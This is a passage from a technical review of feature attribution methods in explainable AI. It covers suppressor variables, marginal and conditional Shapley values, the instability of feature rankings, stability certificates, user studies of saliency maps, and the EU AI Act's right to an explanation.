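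For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$, and users can move by at most 1 and need to raise the output by 0.5. Moving right by 1 adds $2x + 1$, which is enough exactly when $x$ is at least −0.25. By symmetry, moving left is enough exactly when $x$ is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero between these points, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

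Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with an automatic check on profile pictures. The check squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too low. A user whose picture has almost no contrast could fix it by making the background either darker or lighter. For one such picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave zero for every pixel. LIME, when given the person and the background as its two regions, gave every pixel the same large positive score, but brightening every pixel equally would not change the contrast.

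The theorem covers every attribution method, not only complete and linear ones, but the failure it guarantees can be limited to a single input. For $x^2$, SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which points in a successful direction everywhere except at exactly 0. In practice, the problem extends to inputs near 0, where scores close to zero make the feature look unimportant.

In their example for Integrated Gradients, the method fails at many more inputs. With the model $e^{-x^2}$ and a baseline of 0, the score is negative on both sides of zero, although lowering the output from $x = 2$ requires moving right. The cause is again the sign problem, and dividing by the distance from the baseline would correct the direction everywhere except at the baseline.

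Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation. This seems right, since two similar people should get different advice when they are on opposite sides of a point where the best direction switches. The conflict disappears if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but most complex models don't. A more general remedy is to report all the directions that would work. The owner of the grey picture would then learn that the background can be made either darker or lighter.

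### Do real networks meet the conditions?

A trained network has a fixed number of weights, so it cannot fit an unlimited number of random labels, and the negative results of Günther and colleagues do not apply to it exactly. But large networks are flexible enough to come close in practice. For example, the networks in Adebayo and colleagues' label test could memorise shuffled labels, and Rademacher complexity essentially measures this ability.

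The positive results don't apply directly to ReLU networks either, because the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ limits how fast it changes. But the network is exactly linear between these jumps, and anyone with access to the weights can calculate how far the linear region extends. In the earlier example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 and the only jump is at $x = 1$, so the gradient is exact for any change smaller than 1. Reporting this distance with the gradient would make the explanation valid over a region. In large networks, these regions tend to be so small that the guarantee would rarely cover a change that users care about.

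Networks with smooth non-linear functions have a finite $\beta$, though it may be very large. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have trained accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so people who are still choosing a model may be able to meet the condition. The result for shallow trees covers only a single tree, but people often use SHAP to explain sums of hundreds of trees, which can be far more flexible.

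Users also tend to see more than one explanation. Günther and colleagues state that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. This is clear for gradients, because we can draw a small circle around each explained input and repeat the argument. It cannot be true of every conceivable method, because two explanations could each contain half of a coded message that makes sense only with both halves.

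If the model is smooth, more explanations help, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of features. With $\beta = 6$ and one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, explanations that give the output and gradient at five evenly spaced inputs determine the model everywhere to within 0.03. With ten features, a grid with the same spacing has $5^{10}$ points, or almost 10 million.

All of this assumes that the explanations are honest. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a provider who may supply misleading ones. An auditor, or a group of users, pools many decisions and their explanations and checks whether they are consistent. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. If an explanation describes only a small neighbourhood, the auditor needs another input from that neighbourhood to contradict it, and with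 many features there may be none in the pool.

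## What happens to the theory when input features are correlated?

When features are correlated, a model may need a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. For example, someone weighing flour in a bowl has to know the weight of the empty bowl, even though a heavier bowl doesn't mean more flour. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

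### A necessary feature unrelated to the target

In the simplest case, the target $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise $d$ is independent of $z$. The model has two features:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly, so a model with both features can always be right. If $d$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a model with only $x_1$ can guess $z$ correctly 69 per cent of the time, and a model with only $x_2$ can do no better than chance.

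Shapley values depend on how we fill in missing features. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset and ignore the features we already know. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the known features. These are the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for two inputs with $z = 1$:

| Attribution | Input (2, 1) | Input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
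| Marginal Shapley values | 2 and −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All three methods give $x_2$ a non-zero score. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the weights 1 and −1 suggest equal contributions, even though $x_2$ contains only noise. Marginal Shapley values can be even more misleading, because for the input (0, −1) they give $x_2$ all the credit.

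The conditional values are non-zero for a different reason. If we know only $x_2$, we still expect an output of 0. But if we know $x_1 = 2$, we expect 0.46, and learning $x_2$ raises this to 1 because it reveals how much of $x_1$ is noise. The Shapley value averages the two changes, 0 and 0.54, which gives 0.27.

### Which methods give suppressors credit

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a more general version. Both features contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, but only $x_1$ also contains the target. The best classifier's weight on $x_2$ is then $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times its weight on $x_1$. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. Keeping only the highest-scoring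 features therefore doesn't get rid of suppressors.

| Method | Suppressor's score |
|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients | Not zero |
| Marginal and conditional Shapley values | Not zero |
| Permutation importance: shuffle a feature's values and measure the loss of accuracy | Not zero |
| Nearest counterfactual | Changes the suppressor too |
| Pattern: the covariance between a feature and the model's output | Zero |
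| M-plot: the average output at each value of a feature | Flat |
| FIRM: how much that average varies | Zero |

Wilming and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients on a linear model mistakenly contains squared feature values. The correct score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. This score is also non-zero unless the feature equals its baseline, so their conclusion stands.

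Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of the last three methods to their use of the training data as well as the model, but this can't be the whole reason, since conditional Shapley values also use the data. The successful methods relate each feature to the output separately, whereas conditional Shapley values also measure what a feature adds once others are known. The same difference appears in a method that uses Shapley values to divide $R^2$, a measure of model fit, among features. The suppressor gets zero if the method reuses one model for every set of features, but not if it trains a new model for each set.

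Experiments on simulated data with known suppressors agree with the algebra. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), SHAP, LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and permutation importance all assigned importance to the suppressors. According to the same article, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. In a plausible medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age would get an importance score.

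### Testing methods against a definition

Haufe and colleagues use suppressors to argue that researchers should validate a method against a stated notion of correctness. As a minimum, they propose the statistical association property, which allows a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people implicitly rely on this property when they use attributions to find faults in a model, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for age would probably conclude that the disease depends on age.

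Occlusion tests can't detect the problem. Setting $x_2$ to zero in the first example lowers the model's accuracy from 100 to 69 per cent, so the test would count a high score for $x_2$ as correct. Using a simple model instead of a network doesn't help either, since the example is already a linear model with two weights. The same weights would mean something else if the features were independent, because the model would then be combining two pieces of evidence instead of removing noise.

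Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the problem formally before they design a method, then prove that the method solves it, test it on data with known correct answers, and only then assess robustness and other secondary qualities. Pattern partly follows this approach, since it provably rejects the suppressor in the linear examples. A newer method, PatternLocal, extends the idea to non-linear models and has the association property under stated conditions.

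However, the property is too strict for features that matter only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is $x_1x_2$. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so the property requires both to score zero, even though together they determine the target. No complete method with a baseline output of 0 can satisfy this requirement, because its scores must sum to 1 or −1.

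Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use nearly the same example to show that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (They use the values 0 and 1, for which each feature is in fact associated with the product, but the point holds for 1 and −1.) Their solution is to add causal knowledge. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, with a blood glucose reading of

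$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. A reading of 130 is about what we would expect from a healthy patient who ate 110 grams, or from a diabetic patient who ate 20. Once we know the reading, a big breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely. Conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative relevance, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

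Martin and Haufe set the other features instead of observing them. If we could set the patient's glucose to 130 by outside means, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and we could infer nothing about diabetes from breakfast. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero. The method can still examine features in combination, but we have to know which variables cause which, and we generally can't learn this from data alone.

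### What the model uses

An obvious objection to Haufe and colleagues is that an explanation of a model should show which features the model uses, and the model uses $x_2$. A developer who deleted $x_2$ because its score was zero would make a perfect classifier less accurate.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) justifies marginal Shapley values by separating the real features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. Whatever the causal relations in the world, the entered numbers cause the program's output. We can therefore measure the effect of one number by changing it and leaving the others alone, which breaks any correlation between them.

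In the kitchen scale example, typing in the wrong weight for the bowl changes the program's estimate of the flour. If we instead switch to a heavier bowl and weigh it correctly, the bowl's weight and the total weight rise by the same amount, so the estimate stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, since the output can be statistically independent of a feature that has a large coefficient.

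The reply is right about the model, but it doesn't justify the conclusions people usually draw from the scores. Although a non-zero score for $x_2$ correctly shows that the function depends on this input, it is not evidence that $x_2$ is related to the target. Determining whether it is requires information about the data.

### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. It describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. The two are the same if the features are independent.

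For a linear model with weight $\beta_i$ on feature $i$ and mean value $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. A feature the model doesn't use has zero weight, so its score is zero. Conditional Shapley values can give an unused feature credit if it is correlated with a feature the model uses. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. If both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to train a model that predicts death within five years. Body mass index got conditional credit even though it was never an input to the model.

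Marginal values have a different weakness, because they depend on the model's output for impossible inputs. In the first example, they use outputs such as $f(2, -3) = 5$, although the output for any possible input is 1 or −1. A complicated model may behave erratically on impossible inputs because training did not constrain its output there.

Chen and colleagues illustrate each choice with an experiment. In the loan experiment, they ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because the model's log-odds are linear and $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much they fall when feature $i$ is set to its average.

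In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those the model left out. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

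The slogan "true to the data" can mislead, because conditional values still give credit to suppressors. *Null importance* (2026) similarly separates causal influence from statistical association and usefulness for prediction. A feature has no causal importance if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the target unchanged. For the suppressor $x_2$, the possible questions have different answers:

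| Question | Answer for $x_2$ | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if we change only this input? | Yes | Gradient, marginal Shapley values |
| Does learning its value change the output we expect? | Only if we know $x_1$ | Conditional Shapley values, which average over both cases |
| Is it associated with the output on its own? | No | Pattern, M-plots |
| Would changing it in the world change the target? | No | Causal knowledge |

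### Why no ranking suits every good model

Correlation can also cause the ranking of features to change when a model is retrained. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other. The models $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ then make identical predictions, but their coefficients rank the features in opposite orders. Chance may determine which of the two models training produces.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking can deal with this in a fully satisfactory way. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset, and define three properties:

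- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** for any two features, one ranks above the other, so there are no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

The Rashomon property is the assumption that, for any two features in a correlated group, there are models that rank them in opposite orders.

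To prove the theorem, suppose model A scores income higher than debt, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for model B. But a ranking that is faithful to model B must put debt first, which is a contradiction. Putting debt first would cause the same conflict with model A. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property.

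The proof does not rely on correlation, which matters only because it can lead good models to score features differently. Caraker and colleagues show that this must happen if two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If the type of model allows it, swapping the two features inside a model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped.

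Real features can be strongly correlated without being interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset. The perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48 per cent of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2 per cent of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. On a set of consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. The paper's subtitle, which claims impossibility "under collinearity" (strong correlation), is therefore too broad.

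Instability still seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, and in 68 per cent of the datasets at least one correlated pair of features flipped order more than 10 per cent of the time. Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't help if the features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles, because the swapping argument still applies.

#### What averaging restores and gives up

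Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging each feature's importance. This restores stability, because the average varies less than the score from a single model. If the true difference between two features is $\Delta$ and the difference varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that an average over $M$ models puts them in the wrong order is about

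$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For perimeter and area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so it takes about 120 models to reduce the probability to 5 per cent. In the experiment, averages over 25 models still flipped 30 per cent of the time. Averages over 50 never flipped, but there were only 50 models in total, so these averages probably all used the same models.

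If the features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and averaging over more models doesn't help rank them. The method should then report a tie, which means giving up completeness, a full ranking of the features. The averages will rarely be exactly equal, so users need a statistical test to decide when to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

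Averaging doesn't remove suppressors. In the first example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.89, but every accurate linear model has to subtract $x_2$, so $x_2$ keeps its score when the model is retrained.

Averaging also gives up faithfulness to the model in use. The theorem limits rankings across retrained models, not explanations of one fixed model, though Bilodeau and colleagues showed that those have limits of their own. Ranking features by a single model's own scores is faithful to that model, and the ranking is also complete if no scores are equal. If a bank uses the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, changing the first input has nine times the effect of an equal change in the second, whatever the average over other models is.

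In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with five correlated income features, 43 per cent of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models. Averaging across the models gave each applicant a stable reason, but it may not be the reason the bank's own model refused them. By contrast, a researcher looking for genes that affect a drug response needs a result that holds across models, because a gene that ranks highly in only one of many equally good models is a poor choice for the next experiment.

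## Does theory help people use explanations?

Some theories give practical advice, such as Han and colleagues' rule for choosing a method. Others let researchers guarantee something about a particular explanation, for example that the selected features determine the output regardless of the rest of the input. Only experiments with users can show whether either helps people understand the model better.

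### Certificates of stability

A common way to present an attribution is to keep the highest-scoring quarter of an image and black out the rest. Restoring a little more of the image can change the network's label, even when the selected part alone keeps the original label and so looks like a good explanation. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), LIME selected parts of a photograph that a vision transformer labeled "loggerhead sea turtle". Adding three more patches changed the label to "coral reef".

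Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call a selection stable if no such addition can change the label. For an image of 64 patches with 16 selected, there are $2^{48}$ possible additions, or about 280 trillion, which is too many to test. Xue and colleagues therefore certify a radius $r$, which means that adding up to $r$ patches cannot change the label. They certify a similar radius for removing unselected patches from the full image.

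To get this guarantee, they change the model. The new model makes copies of the image in which each patch survives with probability $\lambda$, runs the original network on all of them, and averages the class probabilities. Adding one patch to the selection then matters only in the share $\lambda$ of copies that keep it, so no averaged probability can change by more than $\lambda$. At worst, each added patch lowers the leading class by $\lambda$ and raises the runner-up by $\lambda$. The label is therefore safe up to

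$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the averaged probabilities of the top two classes for the selected part.

With $\lambda = ¼$ and probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, the radius $r$ is 1.6, so the certificate covers one extra patch. With probabilities of 1 and 0, it would cover two. Setting $\lambda$ to ⅛ doubles the radius, but each copy then shows the network only about an eighth of the image, and accuracy falls. The drop was especially large for ResNet-50.

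The method works with any classifier and any attribution method, and 64 runs of the network per prediction are enough. However, the certificate describes the averaged model, so it is useful only to people willing to deploy that model. The certificate is also conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the label, they often had to add up to half of the image before finding any.

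Jin and colleagues keep the original model and give up the absolute guarantee. They try random additions of up to $r$ patches and report the share that leave the label unchanged, which they call the stability rate. To estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

additions. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs, however large the model is and however many features it has. On image models, the selections from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods. On RoBERTa, a language model, the methods were harder to tell apart.

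The stability rate can hide rare failures. If 59 random additions all leave the label unchanged, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues count this as certifying "hard" stability, but some additions could still change the label, which the certificate of Xue and colleagues rules out. The rate is also a poor measure of stability under small additions, because most possible additions are large. If 147 patches are unselected, about 93 per cent of the possible additions of up to ten patches contain exactly ten.

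Neither certificate tests whether the attribution scores are right. A random selection or one based on an edge detector could also get a certificate, and selecting the whole image gives perfect stability.

### Proofs that some features are enough

In a stability certificate, the unselected patches are either black or unchanged. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lets the unselected features take any values within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if the network gives the same class for all those values.

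One of their examples is a small network with three inputs between 0 and 1, whose current values are 0, 1 and 1. If we fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary, the score for class 2 stays between 46 and 55, and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22. The second and third inputs are therefore enough to determine the class, and so is the third by itself.

To find a sufficient set, an algorithm starts with all the features and drops them one at a time. Each time, a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the class, and if they don't, the algorithm puts the feature back. Each check is an NP-complete problem, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the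 original output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

The table shows average times per image, along with how often the sets from Anchors, a fast method based on random sampling, turned out to be sufficient:

| Images | Original network | With merged neurons | Anchors sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
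| Handwritten digits | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% |

Anchors took about a second or less. The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which only looks for rules that hold with high probability, but anyone who reads its output as a guarantee will usually be wrong.

The proofs apply to the deployed network itself and answer a clear question, but they can be hard to use. When Bassan and colleagues stopped the search after 100 seconds, explanations of handwritten digits still contained an average of 204 of the 784 pixels. The explanation also depends on the distance $\varepsilon$. If no change within that distance can alter the class, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation is blank.

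#### The smallest sufficient set

Dropping features one at a time can miss a smaller set that is enough to guarantee the prediction. Suppose a model outputs yes if $x_1 = 1$ or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. For an input where all three are 1, an algorithm that drops $x_1$ first ends with $x_2$ and $x_3$. It needs both of these, but $x_1$ alone would have been enough. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the larger set subset-minimal and the smaller one cardinally minimal.

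Finding the smallest set is much harder. For general networks, it can take an exponential number of verifier checks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026). For neural additive models, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, because these models compute a separate function of each feature and add the results. But they cannot represent interactions between features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that allowing interactions among even a fixed, limited number of features makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks.

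To get around this, they suggest either using models whose interactions overlap little or asking for a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Under the stronger guarantee, each part of the model may choose its own value for a feature that several parts share. Suppose two parts share $x_2$ and the other features are fixed. The first part outputs −2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3 if $x_2 = 1$, while the second outputs 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the fixed features are sufficient. But if each part could choose its own value, the total could be −4, so the stronger guarantee fails. The method may therefore include features that the explanation doesn't need. Still, across nine benchmarks it gave much smaller explanations than standard algorithms, for models that were more accurate than ordinary additive ones.

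### What people infer from a saliency map

Certificates and proofs describe the model, whereas *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) tries to predict what a person will conclude from a saliency map. The theory assumes that people start by expecting an AI system to see an image as they do, then compare its map with the one they would draw themselves. For example, if the map resembles the one they would draw to justify the label "quill", they become more confident that the system chose "quill".

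The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule. For a map $e$ of an image $x$,

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, \exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c))\bigr].$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely people think label $c$ is when they have no map, $e^P_c$ is the average map that people draw for that label, and sim is cosine similarity. The number $\lambda$, which Yang and colleagues estimated from the data, sets how strongly people react to a mismatch. It is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the stability certificates.

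In a made-up example, suppose people give "toaster" a probability of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2, and the system's map has a similarity of 0.3 to their drawings for "toaster" and 0.8 to those for "quill". If $\lambda$ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, which raises its probability to about 0.75.

Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tested them on 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. One group of 41 saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants drew the regions they considered important for each label.

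Without maps, people chose the photograph's correct label in 73 per cent of trials, which fits the assumption that they expect the network to agree with them. The maps raised the share of correct guesses about the network's label by 14 percentage points for photographs it got wrong, but lowered that share by about 3 points for those it got right. They made guesses worse for 33 of the 89 photographs.

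The data supported all six preregistered hypotheses. In particular, the theory predicted people's answers better than their expectations without a map did, and it predicted them less well when the researchers replaced its measure of similarity with simple pixel differences. Yang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and observed accuracy for each photograph. They had not preregistered this analysis, and the correlation is probably high largely because the formula's first term comes from people's answers to the same photographs without maps.

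The formula has no term for whether the map is faithful. If a network recognises toasters by the kitchen tiles behind them, a faithful map will highlight the tiles. It will then differ from the maps people draw for "toaster" and push them towards the wrong label. Developers can therefore use the theory to identify when an accurate map is likely to mislead, but they need people to draw maps for every image and label.

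### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

People often use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on a spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Several of the researchers who developed the randomisation test studied this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They trained some networks to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three.

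The maps generally highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when a network ignored it. For dog photographs with a tag, the researchers compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity (SSIM) was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that didn't. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blur.

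They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal, and others didn't. They saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, results from TCAV (which measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects the output), or no explanation. These are the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on a spurious signal, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

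| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The other explanations helped somewhat by making people more hesitant, but a rating of 3 wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Adebayo and colleagues advise people to decide which signal they suspect, find images that contain it, and compute the attribution for the class it might indicate.

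This advice helps more against missed faults than against false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026) found that every attribution method it tested gave watermarks high scores, whether the watermarks had been informative, uninformative or absent in training. It concludes that conspicuous properties of the image largely determine the scores. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more optimistic view, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

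### Does a more accurate map help people more?

A direct test of whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict how the output will change when the input changes. A refused loan applicant needs counterfactual simulation to predict how changes to the application would affect the decision.

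Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation to test whether more correct explanations lead to better understanding. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak or valley, which determined its class but looked much like the random bumps around it. A heat map marked the position of the added peak or valley. The researchers shifted the heat map to overlap the true position by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and each participant saw only one level. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

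| Overlap | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly mattered between the top and the bottom of this range. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent correctness was inconclusive, since the data fit both no loss of accuracy and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold, because people's accuracy hardly fell between 70 and 55 per cent correctness. But people were already close to guessing at 70 per cent, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

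Even a fully correct heat map helped only some participants; their accuracy tended to be either very high or near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heat map was fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor way to detect a bad one.

Shifting a single highlighted region is a simple kind of error, and real attributions can go wrong in other ways. The study's advantage is that it varied only correctness, while earlier studies compared whole methods, whose maps also differ in detail and appearance. Baer and colleagues report that one earlier study, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link between measures of correctness and people's predictions, and a negative link for some datasets.

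### Cards and checklists

A cheaper way to bring theory to users is to write down what researchers know about each method. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard summary with ten attributes:

- **How the method works:** whether it gives the same map every time, how much depends on its settings, whether it needs access to the model's internals, how much computation it takes, and how easily a non-specialist can understand what the scores mean.
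- **What the map responds to:** changes to the input, the label and the model.
- **How people perceive the map:** whether it avoids highlighting more than necessary, and whether its appearance matches the meaning of the scores.

Users need different things from explanation methods, which is a reason not to rank the methods. In interviews with nine users, a radiologist wanted a method that always gives the same map, since a small shift could affect a diagnosis. A model developer preferred some variation, because it might reveal several reasons for the same output. The radiologist also worried about badly chosen settings. For example, black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would score them as unimportant.

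Before seeing the cards, the interviewees had chosen methods by popularity or familiarity, much like the practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. With the cards, they compared methods on the attributes that mattered to their work. This is encouraging, but nine interviews cannot show that the cards lead to better choices, let alone better decisions about models.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that report attributions. Its ten items are:

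1. the model and the output to explain
2. what counts as a feature, and how the map displays the scores
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
7. the approximation error and any randomness
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that may apply

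They present the checklist as a proposal and give no evidence of its effect. It would make many disagreements easier to trace, but one of their examples shows how a completed checklist can leave out something important. The example records that Integrated Gradients passed a randomisation test, but not whether the maps kept their signs, which the result depended on in earlier experiments. The checklist also has no item for what the reader wants to do with the attribution. A study could fill in every item and still use a complete method to predict what happens when a feature changes, even though Bilodeau and colleagues showed that complete methods cannot guarantee such predictions.

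### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. The right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for hiring and credit scoring. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

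Under the Act's original timetable, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the dates now in force.

The results in earlier sections suggest that a list of attributions would often fail this standard. A refused applicant cannot reliably learn from it whether a higher income would have helped. The list may include a suppressor variable as a main reason, which the applicant could easily mistake for a sign of risk in itself. Attributions also do not describe what the bank's staff did with the system's output.

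A reasonable reply is that Article 86 doesn't require attributions or any other specific technique. A bank can run its model again with a higher income and report the result. If the model is small enough, the bank can also prove which facts about the applicant were sufficient for the refusal. Either would be more meaningful to the applicant than a list of scores. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful", so courts may have to decide whether a plain list of the main factors is enough.

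## Do methods that look inside a network have a firmer theory?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity, instead of scoring its input features, to find the algorithm that the network runs. Others trace predictions back to training examples. These methods have precise definitions and some strong theorems, but several of the theorems show that a wrong explanation can pass the usual tests.

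### Matching a network to an algorithm

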